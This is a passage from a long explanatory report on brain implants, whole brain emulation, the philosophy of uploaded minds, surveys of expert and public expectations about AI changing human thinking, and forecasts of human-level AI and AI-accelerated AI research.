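The timing then depends on trials. LINK will follow participants for 24 months, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026), although Neuralink's announcement gave no completion date. If recruitment takes a year or so and the FDA needs another year to review the results, American patients with ALS might be able to get the implant outside a trial in about 2030 or 2031. Such schedules can easily slip, as Synchron's cable shows.

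Approval for healthy people would be a separate, harder step. Regulators can more easily accept a real risk of bleeding or infection for someone who can't speak than for someone who wants to text without a phone. American doctors can legally use an approved device for unapproved purposes, so a few healthy people could get one sooner, and a company could run a small trial in a more permissive country. Earlier implants suggest that wider use would take much longer. The FDA approved the first cochlear implant in 1984, and the number implanted worldwide took nearly four decades to reach a million, even though they offer a valuable benefit that no phone can. Deep brain stimulation has been on sale in the United States since 1997, but no one sells it to improve healthy minds.

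Laser eye surgery is a more encouraging case. Surgeons first tried it on sighted eyes in the late 1980s, the FDA approved it in 1995, and millions of people have since chosen it over glasses that worked well. But the surgery takes minutes, doesn't open the skull and leaves no device behind. Altman has said he wouldn't put an implant in his head, according to UNIAN, though he would like to think a question and have ChatGPT answer.

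Some companies are therefore trying to avoid surgery. Merge Labs proposes to use ultrasound, and molecules instead of electrodes. *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bridge Neurotech has raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound from outside the head. In June 2026, Aleph published what it believes is the most detailed image yet of the blood vessels in a living human brain, made through the intact skull. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) points out that even 1,000 electrodes cover at most 0.001% of the brain, while ultrasound could cover much more.

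But thoughts would still have to be decoded from the images of blood vessels. Blood flow changes a second or more after neurons fire, which is too slow to follow speech sound by sound. Molecules that respond directly to neurons could be faster, but they would have to get into the brain, possibly through gene therapy, and regulators would probably be as cautious about that as about surgery.

By the early 2030s, a healthy volunteer could plausibly receive a device that reads movement or speech, since that mainly requires a willing company and one regulator's permission. Such devices seem unlikely to be on ordinary sale to healthy people before the 2040s, unless a non-surgical method works well or AI greatly speeds up the research. Trial schedules can't be used to predict when an implant could do part of a healthy person's thinking, because researchers don't yet know what such a device would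 have to send to the brain.

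## Could a human mind be moved onto a computer, and when?

Whole brain emulation would avoid the problem of what to send into a brain, because engineers would copy everything in a person's head, including her thoughts. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, divides the job into three stages.

1. Scan. Technicians preserve a brain with chemicals, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice through a microscope that can show individual synapses.
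2. Translate. Software lines up the pictures, traces every neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses and works out how each part behaves.
3. Simulate. A computer calculates how all the parts affect one another from moment to moment, and links the model to a simulated body and surroundings.

The scan destroys the brain, so with present methods the person would have to be dead already or die in the process.

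In principle, a mind could be copied onto a computer without anyone understanding how the brain produces thoughts. Someone can copy out a Hungarian novel accurately without knowing any Hungarian, and an engineer who copied every relevant part of a brain would likewise get its memories and sense of humour. A chatbot that imitates a person works differently. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary didn't mention, it would probably make up a memory. A true emulation would remember the event or report that it couldn't.

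### How much detail is enough?

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from rough models of what each brain region does down to quantum physics. Most people at their workshop thought a level between 4 and 6 would be enough. The table gives their estimates for running a human brain in real time.

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Calculations per second | Year a $1 million computer could do the calculations |
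|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008–2023 |
| 4 | Each neuron's spikes | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Electrical activity within each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Chemical concentrations as well | 1 million | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| 10 | Every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

At level 5, for example, the model divides the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ small compartments. Each compartment needs about 1,000 calculations per step, and there are 10,000 steps a second, so the total is about 10²² calculations a second.

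The earlier year in each pair applies if computing gets cheaper quickly, and the later year if it gets cheaper slowly. The slow trend has been more accurate so far. It implied that a billion-dollar computer would reach level 4 in about 2023, and the American supercomputer Frontier, which cost roughly $600 million, reached that level in 2022. On the same trend, a billion dollars would buy enough speed for level 5 in about 2049.

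Zanichelli and colleagues think memory and the movement of data between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing speed does. The largest AI data centres already exceed 10²⁰ calculations a second, though at the lower precision that AI uses. To test computers, researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons and without a map of the connections in any real person's brain.

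The level of detail chosen for the emulation matters more than the price of computers, and nobody knows which level is right. Emulation assumes that details below some scale don't affect the result, just as a computer program gives the same answer however individual electrons move. Turbulent water has no such scale, because tiny eddies can change the whole flow. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if the brain is like that.

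### From a fly's brain to a grain of mouse cortex

In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map, or connectome, of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and people spent about 33 working years correcting its mistakes. In 2025 another team released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

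Scientists have mapped only small samples of mammalian brain tissue. The largest is a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about the size of a grain of sand. The MICrONS Consortium (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then mapped more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses in the same tissue. In 1979, the biologist Francis Crick used such a map as an example of the impossible, according to The New York Times (2025).

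Even this map is unfinished. Software found the synapses, but by January 2025 people had checked only about 1,700 axons (the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals) in a sample with roughly 120,000 neurons. People had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in a similar sample of human cortex.

### What the worm's wiring leaves out

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only roughly 300 neurons, and biologists published a map of their wiring in 1986, after about 15 years of work. Forty years later, nobody has a computer model that behaves like the whole worm.

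One reason is that the electron microscope mostly shows shapes. It can show that one neuron touches another, but it provides little information about which chemicals pass between them, which receptors detect those chemicals, or how strongly the second neuron responds. It also can't track neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can travel between neurons with no shared synapse. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate the worm's neurons and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't spread as expected from the wiring, because some travelled outside the synapses.

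OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can simulate a worm's basic crawling. The BAAIWorm model (2024) simulates 136 neurons and a body, and moves in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical. A real worm also sleeps, searches for mates and learns to avoid smells that have made it ill. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm yet includes neuropeptides.

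Up to half of the synaptic connections can also vary between two worms of the same age and sex. Many of these differences may hardly matter, or each worm may need its own map. Even if they don't matter in worms, a person's memories probably depend on the details that vary between people.

Researchers could fill some of these gaps by recording what every neuron does in a living animal, but no one has yet recorded even 90% of the neurons at once in any species. The best recordings cover around 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and 1% of a mouse's. Light scatters in brain tissue, which limits recordings of single cells to the outer millimetre or so. For a human brain, researchers would have to infer what each neuron does from its structure and chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues want to learn how to do this in worms, flies and fish, where researchers can check the answers, before trying it on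 mammals.

### The fly that wasn't uploaded

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. Its video showed a virtual fly controlled by a model with more than 125,000 neurons, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross claimed that the fly's behaviour was "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics", Futurism reported.

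Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington made a virtual fly walk using a worm's connectome, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. They trained an artificial neural network, by trial and error, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. A worm has no legs, so the ability to walk must have come from the training. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, said that any random network joined to the body this way might produce a walking fly, and that Eon hadn't published enough for anyone to tell whether its model was better than a random one.

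Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, partly agreed, saying it was "not a full blown copy of a fly". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks how the simulated brain could control the body when the model seemed to have no nerve cord. Even Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, wants researchers to agree on criteria for success before anyone makes such claims.

Shiu's earlier work is better evidence of what a connectome can do. He and his colleagues (2024) built a model of about 127,000 fly neurons from their wiring and a prediction of whether each neuron excites or quiets its neighbours. They adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the synapses, yet the model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. Researchers can therefore learn a lot about some circuits from their wiring. But the model's neurons stay silent until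 stimulated, unlike those in a living brain.

### From a cubic millimetre to a human brain

A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres and a human brain about 1.2 million, so the mouse sample gives a rough idea of the work ahead. The sample produced 1.6 petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and was part of a project that cost $100 million. The US National Institutes of Health report in *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception in the mouse brain* that cutting and imaging the slices took 12 days of 12-hour shifts. Wenjing Yin and colleagues (2020), who built the imaging system, put the imaging at just under six months. The table uses both figures.

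| | Mouse sample | Whole mouse brain (× 500) | Human brain (× 1.2 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1.6 petabytes | 800 petabytes | 1.9 million petabytes |
| Time, at 12 days per cubic millimetre | 12 days | 16 years | 39,000 years |
| Time, at six months per cubic millimetre | 6 months | 250 years | 600,000 years |
| Cost | $100 million | $50 billion | $120 trillion |

The data estimates are probably about right. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate from pixel size instead, and get about 1,000 petabytes for a mouse brain and 2 million to 2.8 million petabytes for a human brain.

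The time estimates assume that nobody buys more microscopes. The cost estimates are too high because the $100 million also paid for recording the mouse's brain activity and developing new methods. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a more careful estimate for the mouse, published in 2023 by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. Imaging would take 20 microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Proofreading, in which people correct the software's tracing, would add $7–21 billion. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume, so at the same rates it would need 48,000 microscopes for five years, about $500–700 billion for imaging, and $17–50 trillion for proofreading.

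### What is getting cheaper, and how fast

Proofreading costs are already falling. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, recent AI methods have cut important tracing errors by a factor of ten or more, so proofreading a cubic millimetre of mouse brain should now cost about as much as imaging it. If that held for the whole mouse brain, the total cost of mapping it would fall to roughly $400–600 million. Mapping a human brain would still cost over $1 trillion, half of it for imaging.

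Expansion microscopy might reduce that half. Researchers swell the tissue in a gel until an ordinary light microscope can show the synapses, and coloured labels can mark some of the molecules that an electron microscope misses. Mojtaba Tavakoli and colleagues (2025) imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain, so the method isn't yet faster than the electron microscopes in the Wellcome estimate, but light microscopes usually cost much less. Storage is an easier problem. One compression method shrinks the images by up to 128 times, which would reduce the human data to about 15,000 petabytes.

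According to Zanichelli and colleagues, mapping one neuron cost about $16,500 in today's money for the original worm connectome, and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. The cost fell by a factor of 165 in roughly 39 years, halving about every 5.3 years.

- A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. At $100 each, the map would cost $8.6 trillion.
- Reducing that to $100 billion, somewhat less than the International Space Station has cost, would take 6.4 halvings, or 34 years. That would be about 2059.
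- Reducing it to $1 billion would take 13 halvings, or 69 years, which means the mid-2090s.

These dates could easily be wrong in either direction. Human neurons are larger and more tangled than a young zebrafish's, so $100 is probably too low a starting price. But the price of reading a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $1,000 in 2019, halving roughly every 13 months. If the cost of brain mapping fell that fast, the billion-dollar brain map would arrive around 2040. Better AI could speed up the tracing, while funding cuts could slow all of the work. The US Congress cut funding for the main American brain-mapping programme by 40% in 2024, and it lost another 20% in 2025.

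Researchers will almost certainly map a whole mouse brain before a human one. Davi Bock, a neuroscientist at the University of Vermont, told The New York Times that mapping the mouse brain was "totally doable", and researchers hope to finish within a decade if they can find faster methods. Forrest Collman, who worked on the mouse sample, said of the human brain that "we are not going there anytime soon". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away.

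A human connectome therefore seems plausible in the second half of this century, but a working emulation would also require a second stage, turning structure into behaviour. Researchers haven't completed that stage even for the worm, and it has no falling price to project forward, so little evidence would support a confident date for a human emulation.

### Would an emulation be conscious?

Suppose Ruth dies, technicians scan her brain, and a year later a working emulation greets her sister by name and talks about the hospital. Her sister might reasonably wonder whether the emulation feels anything, and whether it is Ruth. It could be conscious without being Ruth, as an identical twin would be. Sandberg and Bostrom list a conscious mind and a continuing person as separate criteria for success, and don't try to explain how to meet either one.

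The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in reply to those that come in. People outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man understands nothing. Some critics replied that a program could copy the brain of a Chinese speaker, neuron by neuron. Searle then imagined the man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one valve for each synapse. He thought there would still be no understanding, in the man or in the pipes. In his view, simulating a brain on a computer wouldn't produce a mind, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

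But some simulations do the real thing, as when a simulated pocket calculator adds numbers. Searle's critics think the mind is like addition, a matter of what the system does, while Searle thought it was more like rain, which a computer can simulate without getting anything wet. They also argue that the whole system could understand Chinese even if the man in Searle's Chinese room doesn't, just as a brain can when no single neuron does.

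David Chalmers, one of the philosophers behind the extended mind thesis, has used a different thought experiment to argue that machines could be conscious. Surgeons replace Ruth's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did, so her behaviour never changes. If she has no experiences after the last replacement, they must have either vanished suddenly when the surgeons replaced a single neuron or faded slowly. Chalmers found sudden loss implausible. If her experiences faded, then halfway through Ruth would see only a faint pink where she used to see bright red, yet she would sincerely insist that nothing had changed. He thought it very unlikely that someone reasoning normally could be so wrong about her own experience, and concluded that she would stay fully conscious.

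Searle had considered the same operation and thought the fading was possible. He described a patient who is going blind and wants to say so, but hears his own voice reporting that he can see. No behavioural test could show who is right, because Ruth would say the same things either way. The argument also assumes that a chip could reproduce all of a neuron's effects on its neighbours, including the chemical ones.

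### Would it be the same person?

Moravec thought a person is a pattern. In *Mind Children* he wrote, "If the pattern is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is jelly." Paul's argument that uploading would let people escape their biological brains depends on a similar view. Ordinary life gives this view some support, since the body replaces much of its material over the years and people survive that without noticing.

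The possibility of copies is a problem for the view that an emulation of a person would be that person. Suppose a future scanner could read Ruth's brain without damaging it. She gets up from the chair with a headache while the emulation starts up across the room, feeling fine. They can't both be the one person who sat down, and most people would say that the woman with the headache is Ruth. If so, it is hard to see how killing her during the scan would turn the emulation into her.

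Susan Schneider makes this objection in *Artificial You* (2019). She argues that people, like other objects, continue to exist by following an unbroken path through space and time. When Ruth walks to the kitchen, she passes through every point on the way. If she were uploaded, only information would move to the computer, and her brain would stay where it was. On Schneider's view, the emulation would be at best a copy, and a person who accepted a destructive scan in the hope of living forever would die.

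Gradual replacement avoids this gap. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of a person's brain each month for 100 months. He thinks the person would probably survive, because it seems odd to say that she died in any particular month. He is much less sure that she would survive having her brain scanned all at once. He says he would be happy to upload gradually if the alternative was falling further behind.

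Some philosophers would say that identity matters less than it seems. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people should care about whether someone in the future will have the right connections to their memories, intentions and character. An emulation could have these connections. Ruth might then have nearly as much reason to look forward to its life as to her own old age, even if it wasn't strictly her.

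*Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, an essay in The New Atlantis, argues that an uploaded mind would soon have little in common with the person it came from, because bodies shape what people want and who they are, and the machine would think far faster, forget nothing and have different senses. The essay compares the two to an adult and the baby she once was, and concludes that uploading might mean the death of the self. The comparison could equally support the opposite conclusion, since most people believe they were once babies. The argument is also weaker for an emulation that runs at normal speed in a realistic simulated body. But it does suggest that someone could survive the upload and still, after enough upgrades, have little in common with her former self.

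### Changed minds or extra minds

The answer determines whether emulation would change human minds. If Moravec is right, Ruth's mind has moved from brain tissue to a computer, a fundamental change in its physical basis. If Schneider is right, Ruth's mind ended with her brain, and the emulation is a new mind that remembers her life. Emulations like hers could change living people's minds only indirectly, for example through conversation. If Searle is right, the emulation is only a very good imitation of a mind.

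Even if Moravec's view is right, a scan that left the brain intact wouldn't give the woman being scanned a different mind. She would go home with the same brain, and she and the emulation might disagree about which of them owned the house.

Gradual replacement best fits the idea of changing an existing human mind, because the same person could plausibly be there throughout. It is also the hardest method to develop. Researchers have already progressed from slicing and scanning a worm's nervous system to doing the same with a fly's brain and a piece of a mouse's. Gradual replacement would require an artificial neuron that could take over from a living one without disturbing its thousands of connections. No one has yet made such a replacement, and surgeons would have to do it billions of times in someone who was awake and going about her life.

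## What do experts and the public expect, and by when?

Between 27 December 2024 and 1 February 2025, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed technology experts on how AI would change people by 2035, and 301 answered at least part of the survey. The center asked how much "people's native operating systems and operations" would change as they adapt to advanced AI. Of the experts who answered that question, 61% expected "deep and meaningful" or "fundamental and revolutionary" change, 31% expected moderate, noticeable change, and 8% expected barely perceptible or inconsequential change, according to the university's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human*.

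Another question was how AI might change "the essence of being human", meaning how people act, what they value, how they live and how they see themselves. Only 6% expected little or no change. Half expected roughly equal changes for better and worse, 23% expected mostly changes for the worse, and 16% expected mostly changes for the better.

The experts also judged 12 traits separately. More of them expected harm than benefit in nine: deep thinking, social and emotional intelligence, confidence in one's own abilities, trust in shared values, mental well-being, empathy and moral judgment, independence, sense of identity and purpose, and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). They were more hopeful about curiosity and learning, decision-making, and creativity. The Imagining the Digital Future Center wrote that most of these experts expected mainly negative change in the first nine.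 That overstates its figures, because even for deep thinking only 50% expected harm, while 21% expected benefit.

### Who answered, and what they had in mind

Elon University calls the canvass non-scientific because the sample was not random. The centre chose whom to invite, and people who think AI will transform humanity may have been more willing to answer. For a similar canvass a year later, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) invited more than 4,000 experts, and 386 took part. The 61% therefore describes the people who replied and may not hold for technology experts in general. The people the centre quotes most prominently include several futurists, an investor and a co-inventor of the internet's basic protocol, whose expertise is not in measuring attention or memory.

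The centre also left the experts to decide what "fundamental" meant, and their essays describe different kinds of change. Ken Grady warned of "self-inflicted AI dementia" as people relied too much on machines. Rabia Yasmeen thought AI agents might do up to six hours of digital chores a day, leaving people more time for spiritual and emotional life. Paul Saffo predicted a multi-trillion-dollar company with no human employees except the executives and directors required by law. Grady described a loss of mental ability and Yasmeen described a different use of time, while Saffo's company could exist without changing anyone's mind.

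Even if all 301 experts had meant the same thing, their agreement would not be evidence that AI can cause such a change. Most experiments on AI and unaided skill were still unpublished when the canvass closed, and nobody had followed users for ten years. The experts were mostly extrapolating from what they had seen of social media, search engines and early chatbots.

### American adults in July 2025

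The centre put nearly the same questions to the public from 17 to 20 July 2025. The sample was much better this time, with 1,005 American adults from a panel that the polling company SSRS recruits mainly by choosing home addresses at random. The margin of error was 3.5 percentage points. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) reported that 34% expected "deep and meaningful change" by 2035 and 18% expected "a fundamental, revolutionary change", a total of 52%. Another 38% expected moderate change, 7% minor change and 3% no noticeable change.

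The table compares the two groups on six of the traits. "Worse" is the percentage who expected more negative change than positive, and "better" is the reverse.

| Trait | Experts: worse | Experts: better | Public: worse | Public: better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity and willingness to think deeply | 50 | 21 | 53 | 14 |
| Social and emotional intelligence | 50 | 14 | 55 | 9 |
| Metacognition | 36 | 27 | 53 | 10 |
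| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 29 | 42 | 38 | 24 |
| Decision-making and problem-solving | 30 | 40 | 48 | 16 |
| Innovative thinking and creativity | 30 | 39 | 45 | 17 |

The public expected more harm than benefit in all 12 traits, including the three about which the experts were hopeful.

The 52% figure is less reliable than the sampling suggests. When the centre asked about the essence of being human, 20% of the public said they didn't know. The published answers on the size of the change add up to 100% without any "don't know", so some of those people presumably guessed. Respondents had also just answered a dozen items about a "coming Humanity-Plus-AI future", which may have led them to expect a large change.

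Only the top answer, which 18% chose, included the word "fundamental". That figure is probably the better one to compare with the forecasts of Kurzweil or of Paul and Cox, though "deep and meaningful" could also cover a change in habits as large as the one literacy made. The first row of the table is also ambiguous. Someone who thinks people will become too lazy to follow a difficult argument would give the same answer as someone who thinks they will become unable to. The experiments so far give much less reason to expect such a change in basic abilities than a change in habits of thought.

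### Creative thinking and relationships

Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation in Washington, surveyed 5,023 American adults from 9 to 15 June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025). It asked whether the increased use of AI in society would make people better or worse at several things. For thinking creatively, 53% said worse and 16% said better. For forming meaningful relationships, 50% said worse and 5% said better. Opinion was closer on solving problems, where 38% said worse and 29% said better. Between 16% and 20% were unsure about each ability.

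Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic, with 61% expecting people to get worse at creative thinking and 58% at forming relationships, compared with about four in ten of those aged 65 and over. Young adults also use AI more, so unfamiliarity can't easily explain their pessimism. Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren’t Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (December 2025) reported similar results from another SSRS survey. Most respondents were negative about creativity and relationships, but views on solving problems were more balanced.

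Pew's question didn't specify a date or how much worse people would get. A respondent who expected a slight decline and one who expected the end of original thought would both count towards the 53%.

### Other people's minds and one's own

Pew and Elon ran new surveys in 2026 but changed the questions, so the results can't show whether expectations have risen or fallen since 2025.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February about how chatbots affected them personally. It found that 21% said chatbots helped their creativity and 11% said they hurt it. Those are shares of all adults, about half of whom don't use chatbots. Among users, the figures are roughly 43% and 22%. Most users said chatbots neither helped nor hurt their relationships.

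The same contrast appears within a single Elon survey of 1,505 adults, held from 14 to 18 May 2026. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 55% were not confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically, while 15% were. But of the AI users asked about their own critical thinking, 42% said AI had improved it and 8% said AI had made it worse.

Both could be true if careful users gain and careless ones lose. It also fits what communication researchers call the third-person effect, the belief that media influence others more than oneself. In the same survey, 39% of users said they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers, and 51% said they felt lazy or were taking easy shortcuts at least some of the time.

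People's own reports of improvement are weak evidence, since the Turkish pupils who practised with a plain chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less.

In Elon University's *Building Human Resilience for the Age of AI* (2026), 82% of the experts canvassed thought AI would play a significantly larger role in people's lives and in how society works within ten years or less. That could come true if places such as hospitals and tax offices used more AI, without any change in how people think.

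### A forecast that came due in 2020

Elon's researchers asked experts a similar question in 2010, long before chatbots, in a canvass run jointly with Pew. About three-quarters of respondents agreed that by 2020 the internet would have enhanced human intelligence. Six years after that date, it is still hard to say whether they were right, because the statement's wording doesn't settle which evidence should count. People with phones can answer far more questions than they could in 2010, but in the American data from Dworak and colleagues, reasoning scores were falling in the years up to 2018.

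The prediction for 2035 has the same defect, because nobody has said which measurement that year would separate a deep change from a moderate one. Elon's researchers also chose the year themselves and asked how much people would have changed by then. They didn't ask when a fundamental change would come, so an expert who expected one in 2036 and another who expected it in 2300 could both have answered "moderate".

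### Neuroscientists on worms, mice and people

In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked 312 neuroscientists about memory and when uploading might be possible. Some were specialists in engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain. Of the respondents, 70.5% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern of connections between neurons and the strength of its synapses. If they are right, a brain preserved well enough after death might still contain its owner's memories.

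But they didn't agree on which physical features matter, or at what scale. The median estimate was about 40% that anyone could extract any long-term memory from a static snapshot of a brain's structure, and about the same that a preserved brain's structure would be enough, in theory, to create a working emulation. These estimates may be so much lower than the 70.5% because a memory can be stored in a structure that nobody knows how to read.

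The median dates for a successful emulation were:

- the roundworm *C. elegans*, around 2045;
- a mouse, around 2065;
- a human, around 2125.

The typical neuroscientist in this survey expected a computer model of a worm by 2045, the year of Kurzweil's Singularity, but not one of a human until 2125, 129 years after Paul and Cox made their forecast.

These respondents know much more about brains than the average technology expert does, but nobody has a good record of forecasting emulation, because nobody has yet achieved it. Neuroscientists may also underrate how much AI could speed up their work. On the other hand, the survey could be too optimistic. Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which supports preserving people after death in the hope of reviving them, and researchers who find that idea absurd may have been less willing to reply. The 60-year gap between the mouse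 and human dates seems more informative than either date, because it means the typical respondent did not expect success with a small mammal to lead quickly to success with people.

All three dates are for a first success. A human emulation in 2125 might copy only one person, at enormous expense. The survey gives no date by which uploading would be common.

### Implants, and the difference between one and many

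Polls on brain implants mostly measure whether people like the idea. In November 2021 Pew asked 10,260 American adults about a computer chip in the brain that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Its widespread use would be bad for society according to 56%, and good according to 13%, while 78% said they would not want one themselves. People can change their minds about a medical technology once their neighbours have it, so the poll is poor evidence about attitudes in 2060. But it suggests that a company could get a safe implant approved in the 2030s and still find few healthy customers.

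A 2016 Pew survey came closer to a dated forecast. A little over half of American adults thought that computer chips would routinely be implanted in people's bodies within 50 years. Unlike most questions in this field, this one was about wide use. But it also covered chips that don't affect the mind, such as one under the skin that opens an office door.

Forecasting websites should do better, because each question must come with rules for deciding the outcome. On Metaculus, one of the largest, forecasters on a long-running question have rated it very unlikely that brain emulation will be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence. But this forecast is only about which comes first, so it would be correct whether emulation followed human-level AI by five years or by two centuries.

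Questions about implants need to be much more specific to be useful. One could be when an implant will raise a healthy volunteer's score on a standard working-memory test and keep it higher for a year. Another could be when one adult in a hundred will have such a device. The answers could easily be fifty years apart, and a forecaster could reasonably expect the first to happen this century but not the second.

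## Should the change be treated as near or as distant?

The neuroscientists' median date for a human emulation was around 2125, but they may have imagined people doing most of the research. Those who expect the change much sooner usually argue roughly as follows.

1. AI is improving quickly and will soon match the best human researchers.
2. It will then speed up neuroscience, medicine and engineering.
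3. So implants and emulations that look a century away could arrive within a few decades.

Most of the new evidence from 2026 is about the first step. There is much less evidence for the second step, which matters more for human minds.

### When might AI match people?

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely on the AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows the work down much.

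Two founders of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, give slightly later dates. Demis Hassabis, who defines AGI as AI with all the mental abilities people have, said in December 2025 that it could be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he expected it in two or three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Shane Legg usually uses the term for an AI that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can, which is an easier standard to meet. Inc. Russia reported that he has raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

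The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting other questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

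On Metaculus, a "weakly general" AI has to hold a convincing conversation, do well on a school mathematics test and language puzzles, and learn an old Atari game. A stricter question also requires the AI to assemble a model car, so its forecast date depends partly on progress in robotics.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to exist | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
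| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Legg | November 2026 | AI with an ordinary person's mental abilities | 65% chance by 2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with all human mental abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI, including the model car | October 2032 |
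| Superforecasters on the panel | April–May 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts on the panel | April–May 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals | 2050, if before 2100 |

Different definitions explain only part of this spread. AI that can automate all white-collar work would have to do about as much as the panel's AGI, yet the dates given for the two are more than twenty years apart. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, that most of the panel's forecasts were far more cautious than company leaders' warnings.

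Recent experience favours the company leaders. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters underestimated the pace of progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months typically took between six and 18. Todd isn't a neutral judge, because he argued publicly in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, though he rates his own predictions as too slow as well. Someone who forecasts next year's test scores well could also still be wrong about 2050.

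Metaculus users have instead come to expect a longer wait for weakly general AI. In August 2025, their median forecast on *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2027, about 20 months away. By July 2026, it was August 2028, about 25 months away.

### AI that helps to build AI

The AI Futures Project moved its dates mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They estimated that the company's models were improving at 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

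A company can also make faster progress by buying more computers. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training didn't explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. A rate of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, so on this estimate AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times normal. In August, the AI Futures Project had estimated less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with its most aggressive model.

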